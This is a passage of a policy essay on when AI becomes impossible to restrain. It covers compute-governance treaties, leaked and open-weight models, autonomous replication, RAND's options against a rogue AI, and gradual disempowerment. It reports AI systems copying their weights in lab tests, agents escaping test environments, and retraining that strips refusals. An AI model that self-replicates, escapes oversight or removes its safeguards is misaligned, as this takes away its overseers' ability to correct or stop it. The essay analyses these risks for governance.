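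Barnett's table lists three of the five political pathways as reversible, but delay on these still makes AI harder to restrain. If the two governments refuse inspections for four years and then change their minds, the compute needed for a dangerous model will have fallen by a factor of 81, even at the slowest rate in Barnett's range. They will then need a much more intrusive regime than the one they refused.

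### The case for acting early

Since nobody knows where the thresholds lie, Barnett advises governments to act before they have clear evidence. He recommends five measures:

- locate existing AI chips, and require new ones to prove where they are before they will work
- keep chip production concentrated in a few places
- develop reliable ways to monitor what chips are doing
- make developers report what their models can do, so that governments know when to step in
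- begin talks between the United States and China, for example by exchanging the locations of data centres.

None of these measures stops anybody from training a model. Barnett argues that they cost relatively little now and would make restraint possible later. In the worked example, they mainly shorten the time it takes to build the regime, which is useful at any speed of progress. But all five leave research unrestricted, so they don't slow algorithmic progress, and governments that adopted them all could still run out of time.

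Scher and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait to pause until the danger is clearer. A pause has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards inspectors must control everyone who could run it. Governments would therefore have to act while the danger is still uncertain, but the threshold experiments showed that uncertainty does not reliably make people cautious.

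### Objections to restraint

The most obvious drawback of early restraint is that it might be unnecessary. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up America's technological lead, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. Their evidence for such a risk includes a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most gave a lower figure. People who consider the risk negligible have little reason to accept decades without more capable AI, but they might still accept Barnett's five measures, which would sacrifice much less.

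Another objection to compute thresholds is that compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training, and developers can make some models more capable by letting them reason for longer after training. The treaty prohibits training runs 100 times as large as those it leaves unsupervised. If secret research made training 3 times as efficient each year, an unsupervised run could match today's prohibited ones after 4.2 years, or after about 13 months if the gain were 60 times a year. Scher and colleagues answer that officials could lower the thresholds quickly, for 30 days at first and permanently if both governments agreed. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of reasoning might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. Both replies depend on officials noticing in time that algorithms have improved.

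The hardest objection concerns the power governments would gain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development. They might also give ground to authoritarian regimes, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Another concern is that progress might build up during a pause and then reach a society that has had no time to adapt. The essay still holds that people should be in a position to steer or restrain AI development.

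Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, but they consider the alternative worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. They would also restrict chip production and research on better chips, which should limit how much progress builds up during a pause.

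This comparison will only convince readers who expect superintelligence soon, because others will see new powers without a matching danger. The safeguards are also weaker in the draft treaty than in the argument for it. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the treaty, and the council could amend it without any other country's consent. A country that left would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

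Barnett's five measures would not create such a council, but they would require some new powers from the start, because making a chip prove its location before it works gives somebody a say over where it can be used.

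## Models whose copies cannot be recalled

Chips that report their location would help governments stop somebody from training a dangerous model, but they would help much less once the model existed. Its weights are a file that people can copy, which is why Barnett considers such a model almost impossible to undo. Governments and developers could then lose three separate abilities: getting every copy back, preventing people from running the copies, and stopping a model that keeps itself running. Developers have already lost the ability to recall many models, and people have coped with that so far.

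### Copying and deletion

Developers make many copies of a model before they finish training it. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so they put copies of the weights on many groups of chips, which work through different parts of the training data and regularly combine their results. They also save the weights at intervals so that they don't lose weeks of work to a fault. By the end, they have the finished weights on many machines, along with a series of nearly finished versions.

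A company that erased every known copy of a model might well succeed in deleting it, but proving this to somebody else would be harder. Suppose China announces that it has deleted a dangerous model and invites American inspectors to check. They can watch technicians wipe every drive in the data centre, but they can't rule out a copy elsewhere. The 1,000 gigabytes of a top open model would fit on a portable drive, and would take about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. Missile inspectors can compare the number of missiles destroyed with the number that the factories could have built. This method doesn't work for a file, because an extra copy uses up no materials.

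Tamper-proof records of the training would help only partly. *The Closing Window* warns that somebody might still extract the weights from the hardware, and that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He proposes that once a dangerous model exists, governments monitor what its developer runs and watch for attempts to smuggle the weights out, although someone may have taken a copy before the monitoring began.

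In the example, China may have told the truth about deleting the model. But there is no technical way to prove deletion, so the United States still has to plan as if a copy survived, and may decide to build a similar model of its own.

### Why a few chips are enough

Running a language model takes much less hardware than training it. Meta trained the largest version of LLaMA, a model it announced in February 2023, on 2,048 chips for about three weeks. That version has 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Two of the same chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold them.

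The difference comes from the amount of text involved. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text, while running the model takes about two per weight for every token it writes. For a model with *N* weights and *D* tokens of training text,

training compute / compute per token written = 6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D*.

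Meta trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took as much computation as generating 4.2 trillion tokens. A copy generating 100 tokens a second would need more than 1,300 years to do that much computation. But an answer takes only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, so the main requirement for running a copy is enough memory to hold the weights.

The gap is wider for the newest models. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and a few to run. A 1,000-gigabyte file would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, which together cost about $400,000 at 2025 prices. Few private individuals would spend that much, but many universities and medium-sized companies could.

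### A leak and a series of releases

Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already shared them widely. In July 2023, Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

Barnett thinks that if a developer shares weights with a limited group, authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. Meta had even less chance of containing LLaMA, because copies were public before it could react. A single forum post suddenly and visibly ended its technical ability to keep the model among approved researchers.

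Theft could also put copies of a model beyond recall, even if its developer never shared it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Companies could make some security improvements quickly, but others, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years. A company that starts on the slower improvements only after the first theft will be too late to protect the models it has by then.

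Most open-weight models are public because their developers chose to publish them. A leading example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The institute also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months before it.

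The network had no active defenders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A full attempt on a simulated network also cost less with GLM-5.2, at about $46 compared with $85 for Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI compares open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a similar comparison for cyber ability from October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. The estimates differ by subject and date:

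| Comparison | Ability | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier average | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber, long attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

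These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. It found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also notes that outside companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Download figures don't show how widely a model has spread, because they leave out the copies people make afterwards.

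The gap between closed and open models gives defenders some warning. A new ability usually appears first in a closed model, which its developer can still withdraw, and some months later in an open one. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, an open model would match those two between August and November.

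AISI cautions that its results do not predict this. Kimi K3 is a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even so, a hospital that needs a year to replace its old software can't wait for a closed model to demonstrate the danger, because every gap in the table is shorter than a year.

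### Preventing people from using the copies

A government that can't recall a model may still be able to limit its use. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove the files, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual users. A more determined user can get a copy from someone who kept one.

Developers of closed models can see the requests that reach their servers and can ban a customer. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot observe them from a central place, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains. The developer can mark a model so that modified versions can be traced to the original, but these marks are harder to maintain in open models. It can also study how people misuse similar closed products and monitor modified versions that others have put online. This may reveal a common type of misuse but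 not who is responsible.

Safeguards inside the model are also weak, because people can retrain an open model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Developers can do more to prevent this before release. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent harmful retraining ten times as effectively as defences added later, though it may also make the model worse at useful tasks. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it reported that it had retrained them for harmful purposes and that they still fell below its threshold for high capability. This is useful evidence about the retraining methods OpenAI tried, but it doesn't cover methods invented later.

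Governments would still have some control through hardware. The fictional Agent-4 in *AI 2027* is so dangerous partly because 300,000 copies of it do research at once. Someone with the same weights but only 13 chips could run only a tiny fraction of that number. Monitoring large data centres could therefore prevent people from using a downloaded model for research on that scale, even if it could not prevent a small group from using the model to plan an attack. Defenders would have to protect the likely targets of such an attack. Gruetzemacher similarly recommends immediate investment to reduce what an AI could attack in incidents where regaining control is impossible.

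Releasing a model permanently also has advantages. AISI notes that an open model gives its users a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw, which is what the campaigners for GPT-4o wanted. Hospitals can run such a model without sending patients' data to another company, and researchers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh the extra risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous.

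It is hard to decide when a model is no longer weak enough to release. One proposal is to judge each release by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. This excludes harms that people could cause without the new model, but small additions accumulate. If five successive releases each raised the risk of some attack by 10%, the total increase would be 1.1⁵ − 1, or 61%. All five might be released without objection, and none could be recalled afterwards.

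### Models that maintain themselves

A downloaded model does nothing until somebody runs it, so the police could in principle stop its use by finding the people responsible. That would not work against an AI system that could obtain computers, copy its weights to them and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. The system might be a stolen or published model that somebody deliberately set loose, or it might escape from its developer.

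The evidence so far is mostly about the skills such a system would need. In 2025, the British government tested two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, on separate tasks related to replication. According to Bengio and colleagues, both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on other tasks varied more. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks of companies that rent out computers. In at least one laboratory study, a model given the opportunity copied code and weights to new servers, but these were only files that the experimenters had presented as its own.

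More general skills have improved quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models succeed on over 40% of software tasks that take people an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete without help was doubling about every eight months.

A model would have to combine these skills in the right order, over a long period and outside a laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replication takes six steps and that a single failure ends the attempt:

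| Success rate for each step | Chance of completing all six |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% |

A model can therefore do well at each step and still usually fail at the whole task. But this protection could disappear quickly. In the table, raising the success rate at each step from 70% to 90% more than quadruples the chance of complete success. The ability to replicate might therefore arrive fairly abruptly, even if the component skills improve gradually. A model that could retry failed steps would need even less skill at each one.

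A system able to replicate would do so only if it had some tendency to, or if a person told it to. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that a large gap remained between the limited laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence. But their evidence came largely from 2025 models, and AI agents have since broken out of test environments in the incidents that led to the 2026 training pauses.

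### Shutting down the internet

If a self-maintaining system spread around the world, governments might consider drastic measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three for RAND, an American research institute. He assumed that the AI threatened humanity or the survival of the American government and could function without human maintenance. He considered only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice.

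One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground, but the strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding reduces it tenfold, so data centres might survive while the surrounding power grid failed. Other nuclear powers would probably see the explosions as the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that this option would make sense only if it damaged the AI more than it damaged people's ability to fight it, and he doubts that anyone could be sure of that.

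Another option is to shut down the internet, but its designers built it to survive the loss of many parts. Disrupting how networks direct traffic to each other would require control of most of the largest network operators, many of which are outside the United States. The system that looks up internet addresses is more concentrated. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would still work for about a day after those servers shut down, and a capable AI might hardly need the system.

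Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important cables would probably disrupt most traffic without stopping it. At best, an internet shutdown would contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise this without the internet.

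The last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would compete with it for computing power, while others would search for its copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools look more promising than the alternatives, partly because they could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to take whatever computers it could find. They are also highly speculative. A program with strict limits might lose to the rogue AI, but one with enough freedom to defeat it might also escape human control.

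Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, and it does not establish that every self-copying AI would be unstoppable. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which might be enough against a weaker system or one that had not spread far. He mainly recommends that governments coordinate with other countries before a crisis. An agreement to isolate networks or switch off data centres together could take years to prepare, but governments might then be able to use it within hours. Without that preparation, they could pass the point of no return while the AI was still spreading.

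### The comparison with computer viruses

An AI that people cannot get rid of might still not cause a catastrophe. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) made this point by comparing such systems with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without causing the internet to collapse. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, repeated the comparison and added that researchers had described the path from loss of control to catastrophe only in broad terms.

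The comparison with viruses is a good reason not to treat irreversible spread as a disaster in itself. *The Closing Window* also accepts that some self-replicating AI systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. Large models are even harder to spread than viruses, because each copy of a 1,000-gigabyte model needs a dozen expensive chips and the electricity to run them, while a virus can fit unnoticed on an ordinary laptop.

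But viruses are a reassuring example partly because a typical virus can't adapt to attempts to remove it. It exploits particular flaws and becomes less dangerous as people repair them. An AI system that could study the repairs and work out a new plan might remain dangerous after defenders had dealt with its first attack. The history of viruses is therefore good evidence about weak systems that copy themselves, but much weaker evidence about strong ones.

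The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues gives a more useful way to estimate the harm, based on how important the systems around the AI are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to copy itself than an AI with access to a cloud company's computers. A government can still change some of these conditions after a model has spread, for example by keeping AI agents out of power grid control systems. According to the 2026 edition, AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but nobody can reliably predict how their abilities will develop.

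### When an old model becomes more capable

The release of a model's weights happens on a known date, but its importance may become clear only years later, because people can keep improving a model they have downloaded. Within two weeks of the LLaMA leak, researchers at Stanford University had spent less than $600 retraining the smallest version to follow instructions. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek retrained older open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba on the output of its reasoning model R1, making them much better at mathematics.

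Bengio and colleagues report that gains in AI ability increasingly come from methods that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as longer reasoning. Anyone who has an old model's weights can apply many of these methods to it. A test before release can therefore measure what people know how to get the model to do at the time, but not everything it will ever be able to do.

Suppose a company publishes a model in 2026 after careful tests find nothing dangerous. In 2029, somebody publishes a cheap retraining method that enables the model to help design a biological weapon. The point of no return for recalling the model was its release, three years before anyone had a reason to recall it. The company may have made a reasonable decision with the evidence it had. During those three years, governments could still have prevented the harm by restricting research on the method, if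 they had known what to look for.

The draft treaty's limit on further training of older models addresses this problem, but it would be hard to enforce for models that are already public. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could exceed the limit in about ten weeks.

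## Gradual disempowerment and the cost of withdrawing AI

A government might know where every copy of a model is, be able to delete them all, and still leave them running because hospitals, employers and the tax office can't do without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a whole society could reach that state and then lose any say in whether the AI keeps running. In this account, companies, officials and private citizens hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. No AI system rebels, and nobody plans a takeover. The paper came out in January 2025, and a version appeared in July as a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

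The argument starts with why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People control them partly by voting and choosing what to buy. But governments and companies also need people in order to function, so they have a reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content even when nobody forces them to. A government that relies on income tax, for example, needs citizens who are educated and healthy enough to earn an income. If AI systems earned the money instead, the government could neglect the schools and still collect its revenue. It might keep the schools open out of decency or habit, but it would have one less reason to do so.

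Institutions already work against people in some respects. For example, some companies profit from products that harm their customers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make these companies better at selling such products profitably.

### The economy, culture and the state

Most people's influence over the economy comes from their wages, which employers have to pay and businesses then compete for. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at almost everything, including any new jobs that appear. Income would then go mainly to whoever owns or controls the AI, and businesses would produce what those owners want.

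An employer who would rather keep human staff still has to match competitors who replace theirs with AI. AI labour is also easier to expand, because a company can copy a model in hours, while a radiologist takes more than a decade to train. The paper also describes a pressure it calls anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop investing in human skills before AI can replace them. If a hospital trains fewer radiologists now because it expects AI to read all its scans in ten years, it will have to use the AI then, even if the AI turns out worse than expected.

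People would not necessarily become poorer at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks even though their living standards may rise, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs. People could live comfortably under relative disempowerment for years, but absolute disempowerment might follow if AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

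Culture, meaning the ideas and habits that people learn from each other, depends on people in a similar way. A movement that persuades its followers to stop eating soon has no one left to spread it. But AI systems could keep spreading harmful ideas even after those ideas had ruined the people who believed them. They could also produce most news and entertainment, and provide much of people's company. People would then have less influence over the culture that shapes what they want.

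The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, clerks can leak documents, and workers can go on strike. If AI did these jobs, citizens might keep the right to vote but lose most of their means of making the government respect it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil, so they depend less on their citizens. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its voters have kept control of the oil money. Strong institutions can apparently survive this kind of income if they exist before it arrives.

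### Why one loss leads to another

People who lose influence in one area would naturally try to regain it through another. Suppose AI pushes wages down, and voters ask the government to tax AI companies and support people who have lost their jobs. The same change has made the companies rich, so they can spend more on lobbying. AI systems write much of what voters read, which makes it easier to persuade them the change is good for them and harder for opponents to organise. The government now gets more revenue from the companies than from wages, so it has more to lose by upsetting them. If it gives in to them, wages fall further and voters are in a weaker position the next time they try.

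Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human influence to become irreversible, mainly because people would need economic, cultural or political influence to reverse it, and all three would be shrinking together. Any country that went back to human labour would also fall behind those that didn't. Because the change would be worldwide, no unaffected society would be left to help. They think the process could end in human extinction, since keeping billions of people alive and well takes a great deal of land, energy and food. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it, and making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

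In the terms used earlier, this loss is economic at first and later becomes political. While most people still have influence, they can have AI withdrawn, though doing so is expensive. Once they lose that influence, they could not impose a withdrawal even if it were cheap.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the economic stage under the heading "Erosion of Control". In its account, AI systems first write emails, then run complex projects and whole departments, and eventually manage supply chains too complicated for any human. Companies have to use AI to keep up with competitors that use it. This leads to what the paper calls "irreversible entanglement", in which people lose the skills they would need to take over again and switching the AI off would do more and more damage. The paper compares AI with power grids, which nobody can shut off without doing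 enormous damage.

Hendrycks and colleagues give no data for these claims, and the comparison to the power grid is ambiguous. Society has depended on electricity for generations, but few people regard that as a loss of human control, because they have had no reason to want the grid gone. Dependence on AI is dangerous only if people may one day need to withdraw the AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also advises governments to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, even though, by its own account, individually sensible decisions of this kind add up to entanglement. Governments might do so anyway because, as the paper argues, a country that removed AI from its defences would be at the mercy of those that hadn't.

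### When withdrawal stops paying

A simple model can show when dependence becomes a point of no return. All of its numbers are assumptions. Suppose that withdrawing AI today would cost a country 1% of its annual output, and that this cost doubles every two years as AI spreads. People expect AI to do harm equivalent to 5% of annual output, which a withdrawal would avoid. The cost after *t* years is

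*C*(*t*) = 1% × 2^(*t*/2).

It reaches 5% when *t* = 2 × log₂ 5, or about 4.6 years. Before then the country gains by withdrawing AI, and afterwards it loses.

Now suppose that an accident in year 6 convinces people that the expected harm is 20% of output. Withdrawal costs 8% by then, so it is worthwhile again, and it remains so until 2 × log₂ 20, or about 8.6, years from the start. The crossing at 4.6 years was therefore not a point of no return, although the country had good reason to keep AI between then and the accident.

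How long any of this takes depends mainly on how fast the cost grows:

| Cost of withdrawal doubles every | Cost passes 5% after | Cost passes 20% after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 2 years | 4.6 years | 8.6 years |
| 4 years | 9.3 years | 17.3 years |
| 10 years | 23.2 years | 43.2 years |

If the cost of withdrawing AI doubles at a steady rate, a warning that quadruples the expected harm from keeping it always extends the time in which withdrawal is worthwhile by two doubling times. Halving the cost of withdrawal, for example by keeping paper records and trained staff in reserve, extends that time by one doubling time.

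The cost can't double forever, since after 13.3 years it would equal the country's entire output. If it levelled off at 15% of output, a society that feared a 20% loss from keeping AI would gain by withdrawing it at any time. The model also treats withdrawal as all or nothing, but a government might remove AI from the power grid and leave it in advertising. Partial withdrawal like this would often avoid much of the harm and cost much less.

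### What makes the way back harder

The crossing at 4.6 years is final only if there is hysteresis, so that something changes afterwards that a later alarm can't undo.

An ordinary business decision can make AI costly to withdraw. Suppose a translation agency spends €100,000 a year on staff, and an AI service offers the same work for €80,000. The agency switches and dismisses its translators. Hiring and training new ones would cost €150,000, or €30,000 a year spread over five years, so the agency will go back only if the AI service's price rises above €130,000 a year. At €120,000 it stays with the AI, while a rival that never switched keeps its translators. The two agencies face the same prices but choose differently because only one would have to rebuild its staff.

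The same can happen to a country. Suppose the alarm comes in year 7, when withdrawal costs 11.3% of output in the model. That figure excludes retraining people and reopening businesses, which double the cost to 22.6%. Withdrawal then costs more than even an expected harm of 20%, and the last date on which it would have cost less moves from year 8.6 to year 6.6.

Lost skills are hard to restore partly because training takes time, and more money can't always shorten it. If a doctor takes six years to train and the teachers have retired, extra funding won't produce new doctors within months. When businesses close, their suppliers, premises and working routines are lost too, so a hospital that wants to return to paper records may find that nobody prints the forms. Both problems are likely to get worse after the first crossing. Before year 4.6, a cautious government has reason to maintain the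 old way of working because it may soon need it, but afterwards officials see it as waste and cut it.

Lost bargaining power works differently because it changes who makes the decision. The model treats the country as a single decision-maker, but suppose withdrawing AI would cost its owners 8% of national output and save everyone else 20%. The country as a whole would gain. In an economy that runs on human labour, everyone else could strike until the owners agreed to withdraw it. Once AI does the work, a strike costs the owners nothing, so they can refuse. Society would then be close to the captive state Alfour meant by his soft point.

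### Evidence on lost skills and dependence

In the experiment on fractions described earlier, people who lost an AI assistant did worse than people who had never had one. A study of doctors suggests a similar effect. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

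The 19 doctors were all very experienced, which makes the fall more worrying. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the fall. The study also doesn't show how quickly the doctors would recover if they worked without AI again, and the strength of the hysteresis depends on that. If they needed only two weeks of practice, the loss would hardly make AI harder to withdraw.

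People may also hand over their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that it might distort users' view of reality or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. The paper does not treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself, since much depends on whether the advice is sound. It connects these cases to gradual disempowerment through competition, because people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If such teams outperform people working without AI while their output drifts away from human values, much important work could drift too, even with humans still involved in all of it. The study measured only conversations, so this last step, about markets, is conjecture.

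Evidence about businesses mostly measures how many people use AI, not how much the businesses depend on it. A company that drafts letters with AI every day might barely notice its absence, while one that uses it only in payroll might be unable to pay anyone without it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to a study cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Surveys cited by Bengio and colleagues show that use at work has grown considerably since then.

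Italy provided a small test of withdrawing AI in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared software developers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to bypass such blocks. This suggests that developers did not depend heavily on ChatGPT at the time, although some may have recovered by evading the ban. The result could be very different today. Companies could run their own test by switching off their AI for a day and recording which work stops.

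### Decades to adapt

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change society about as slowly as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. A company can adopt a new AI system overnight, but it still has to change its routines, and in dangerous work it has to satisfy regulators too. In the model above, such slow change means a long doubling time. If the cost of withdrawal doubled only every ten years, the country would have 23 years before the first crossing.

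Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree that competition pushes people to give up control. They think poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, so companies will keep people in charge. More and more jobs, they predict, will consist of specifying and supervising what AI does. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. They expect AI to cause serious harm through unemployment, inequality and the decline of democracy, but think these accumulating harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They leave out military AI, where Hendrycks and colleagues see some of the strongest pressure to hand over control.

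*AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that this would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Slow adoption also doesn't undermine Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the process they describe is gradual by definition. But slow adoption does give people more time to build institutions like Norway's.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison of self-driving cars with social media weakens the argument about markets. Competition made social media companies careless, and regulators reacted slowly, because, they explain, it is very hard to prove that a news feed damaged society, while a crash is easy to blame on the car. A slow loss of human influence is much more like the news feed, since nobody could sue an employer for its share of a decline in the bargaining power of labour.

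### Resistance

In the sociological critique *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which Jedlička finds implausible given how people have reacted to new technologies. People respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a bank to fail will withdraw their money and may bring it down, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could cause mass protest or political upheaval before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such a disruption a social singularity.

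This is a fair criticism of a story in which every loop runs the same way. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that the resistance would weaken along with people's economic and political influence. Its success therefore depends partly on when it comes. Workers who strike while their employers still need them can win a great deal, but ten years later they could be just as angry and win nothing. Jedlička identifies ways the course of events might change but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Some could make matters worse, for example if a conflict led governments to adopt military AI faster.

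### Would everybody lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, accepts that wages may disappear but not that humanity as a whole would become powerless. It argues that if AI systems do all the work and own nothing, the income goes to the people who own capital. Even if AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it and give the proceeds to people. Customers with money would still decide what culture to pay for, and anyone harmed by addictive products would lose status and serve as a warning to others. The critic sees a serious risk that wealth and power will end up with a few people, but can't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose theirs. If their AI systems were honest, these leaders would see the danger coming, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement.

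The critic guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since a well-aligned system might govern better than selfish and badly informed people.

Kulveit replied in the comments that income from capital depends on property rights, which depend on a state that enforces them. Taxes also depend on state enforcement. Both answers therefore rely more on the state just as its reasons for serving citizens weaken. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, he describes readers who follow the argument about jobs but avoid its implications for the state or culture. Anyone who relies on the government to fix the economy, and on voters to fix the government, still has to explain why voters would have any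 influence. On culture, Kulveit answered that people get many of their preferences from the culture around them, so customers' choices are a poor defence against whoever produces most of it.

Another reply mentioned that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Good investment advice from an AI would not have helped them. Ordinary financial regulation caused this, not misaligned AI, and governments could change it. But it shows how easily most people can miss out on the income that is supposed to replace their wages.

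The critic also thinks people can deal with the problems as they emerge, because a gradual process leaves time to study it and truthful AI could help. That is reasonable if the process stays reversible. But if skills and institutions decay in the meantime, people may learn what they need to know only after the easy remedies are gone, as in the example where the alarm came in year 7. Measures that keep AI from becoming harder to withdraw, such as training people in work that AI already does, have to start before the evidence is available.

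The critic tried to construct the most convincing version of the scenario and found it more persuasive than expected. In this version, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. Their AI systems do not seek power but are slightly misaligned, and people who use them unscrupulously get ahead. Those people adopt beliefs that justify what they do, and they prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. More cautious people invest sensibly and keep some control, but they are a shrinking minority. The critic judged this scenario coherent, though still not very likely.

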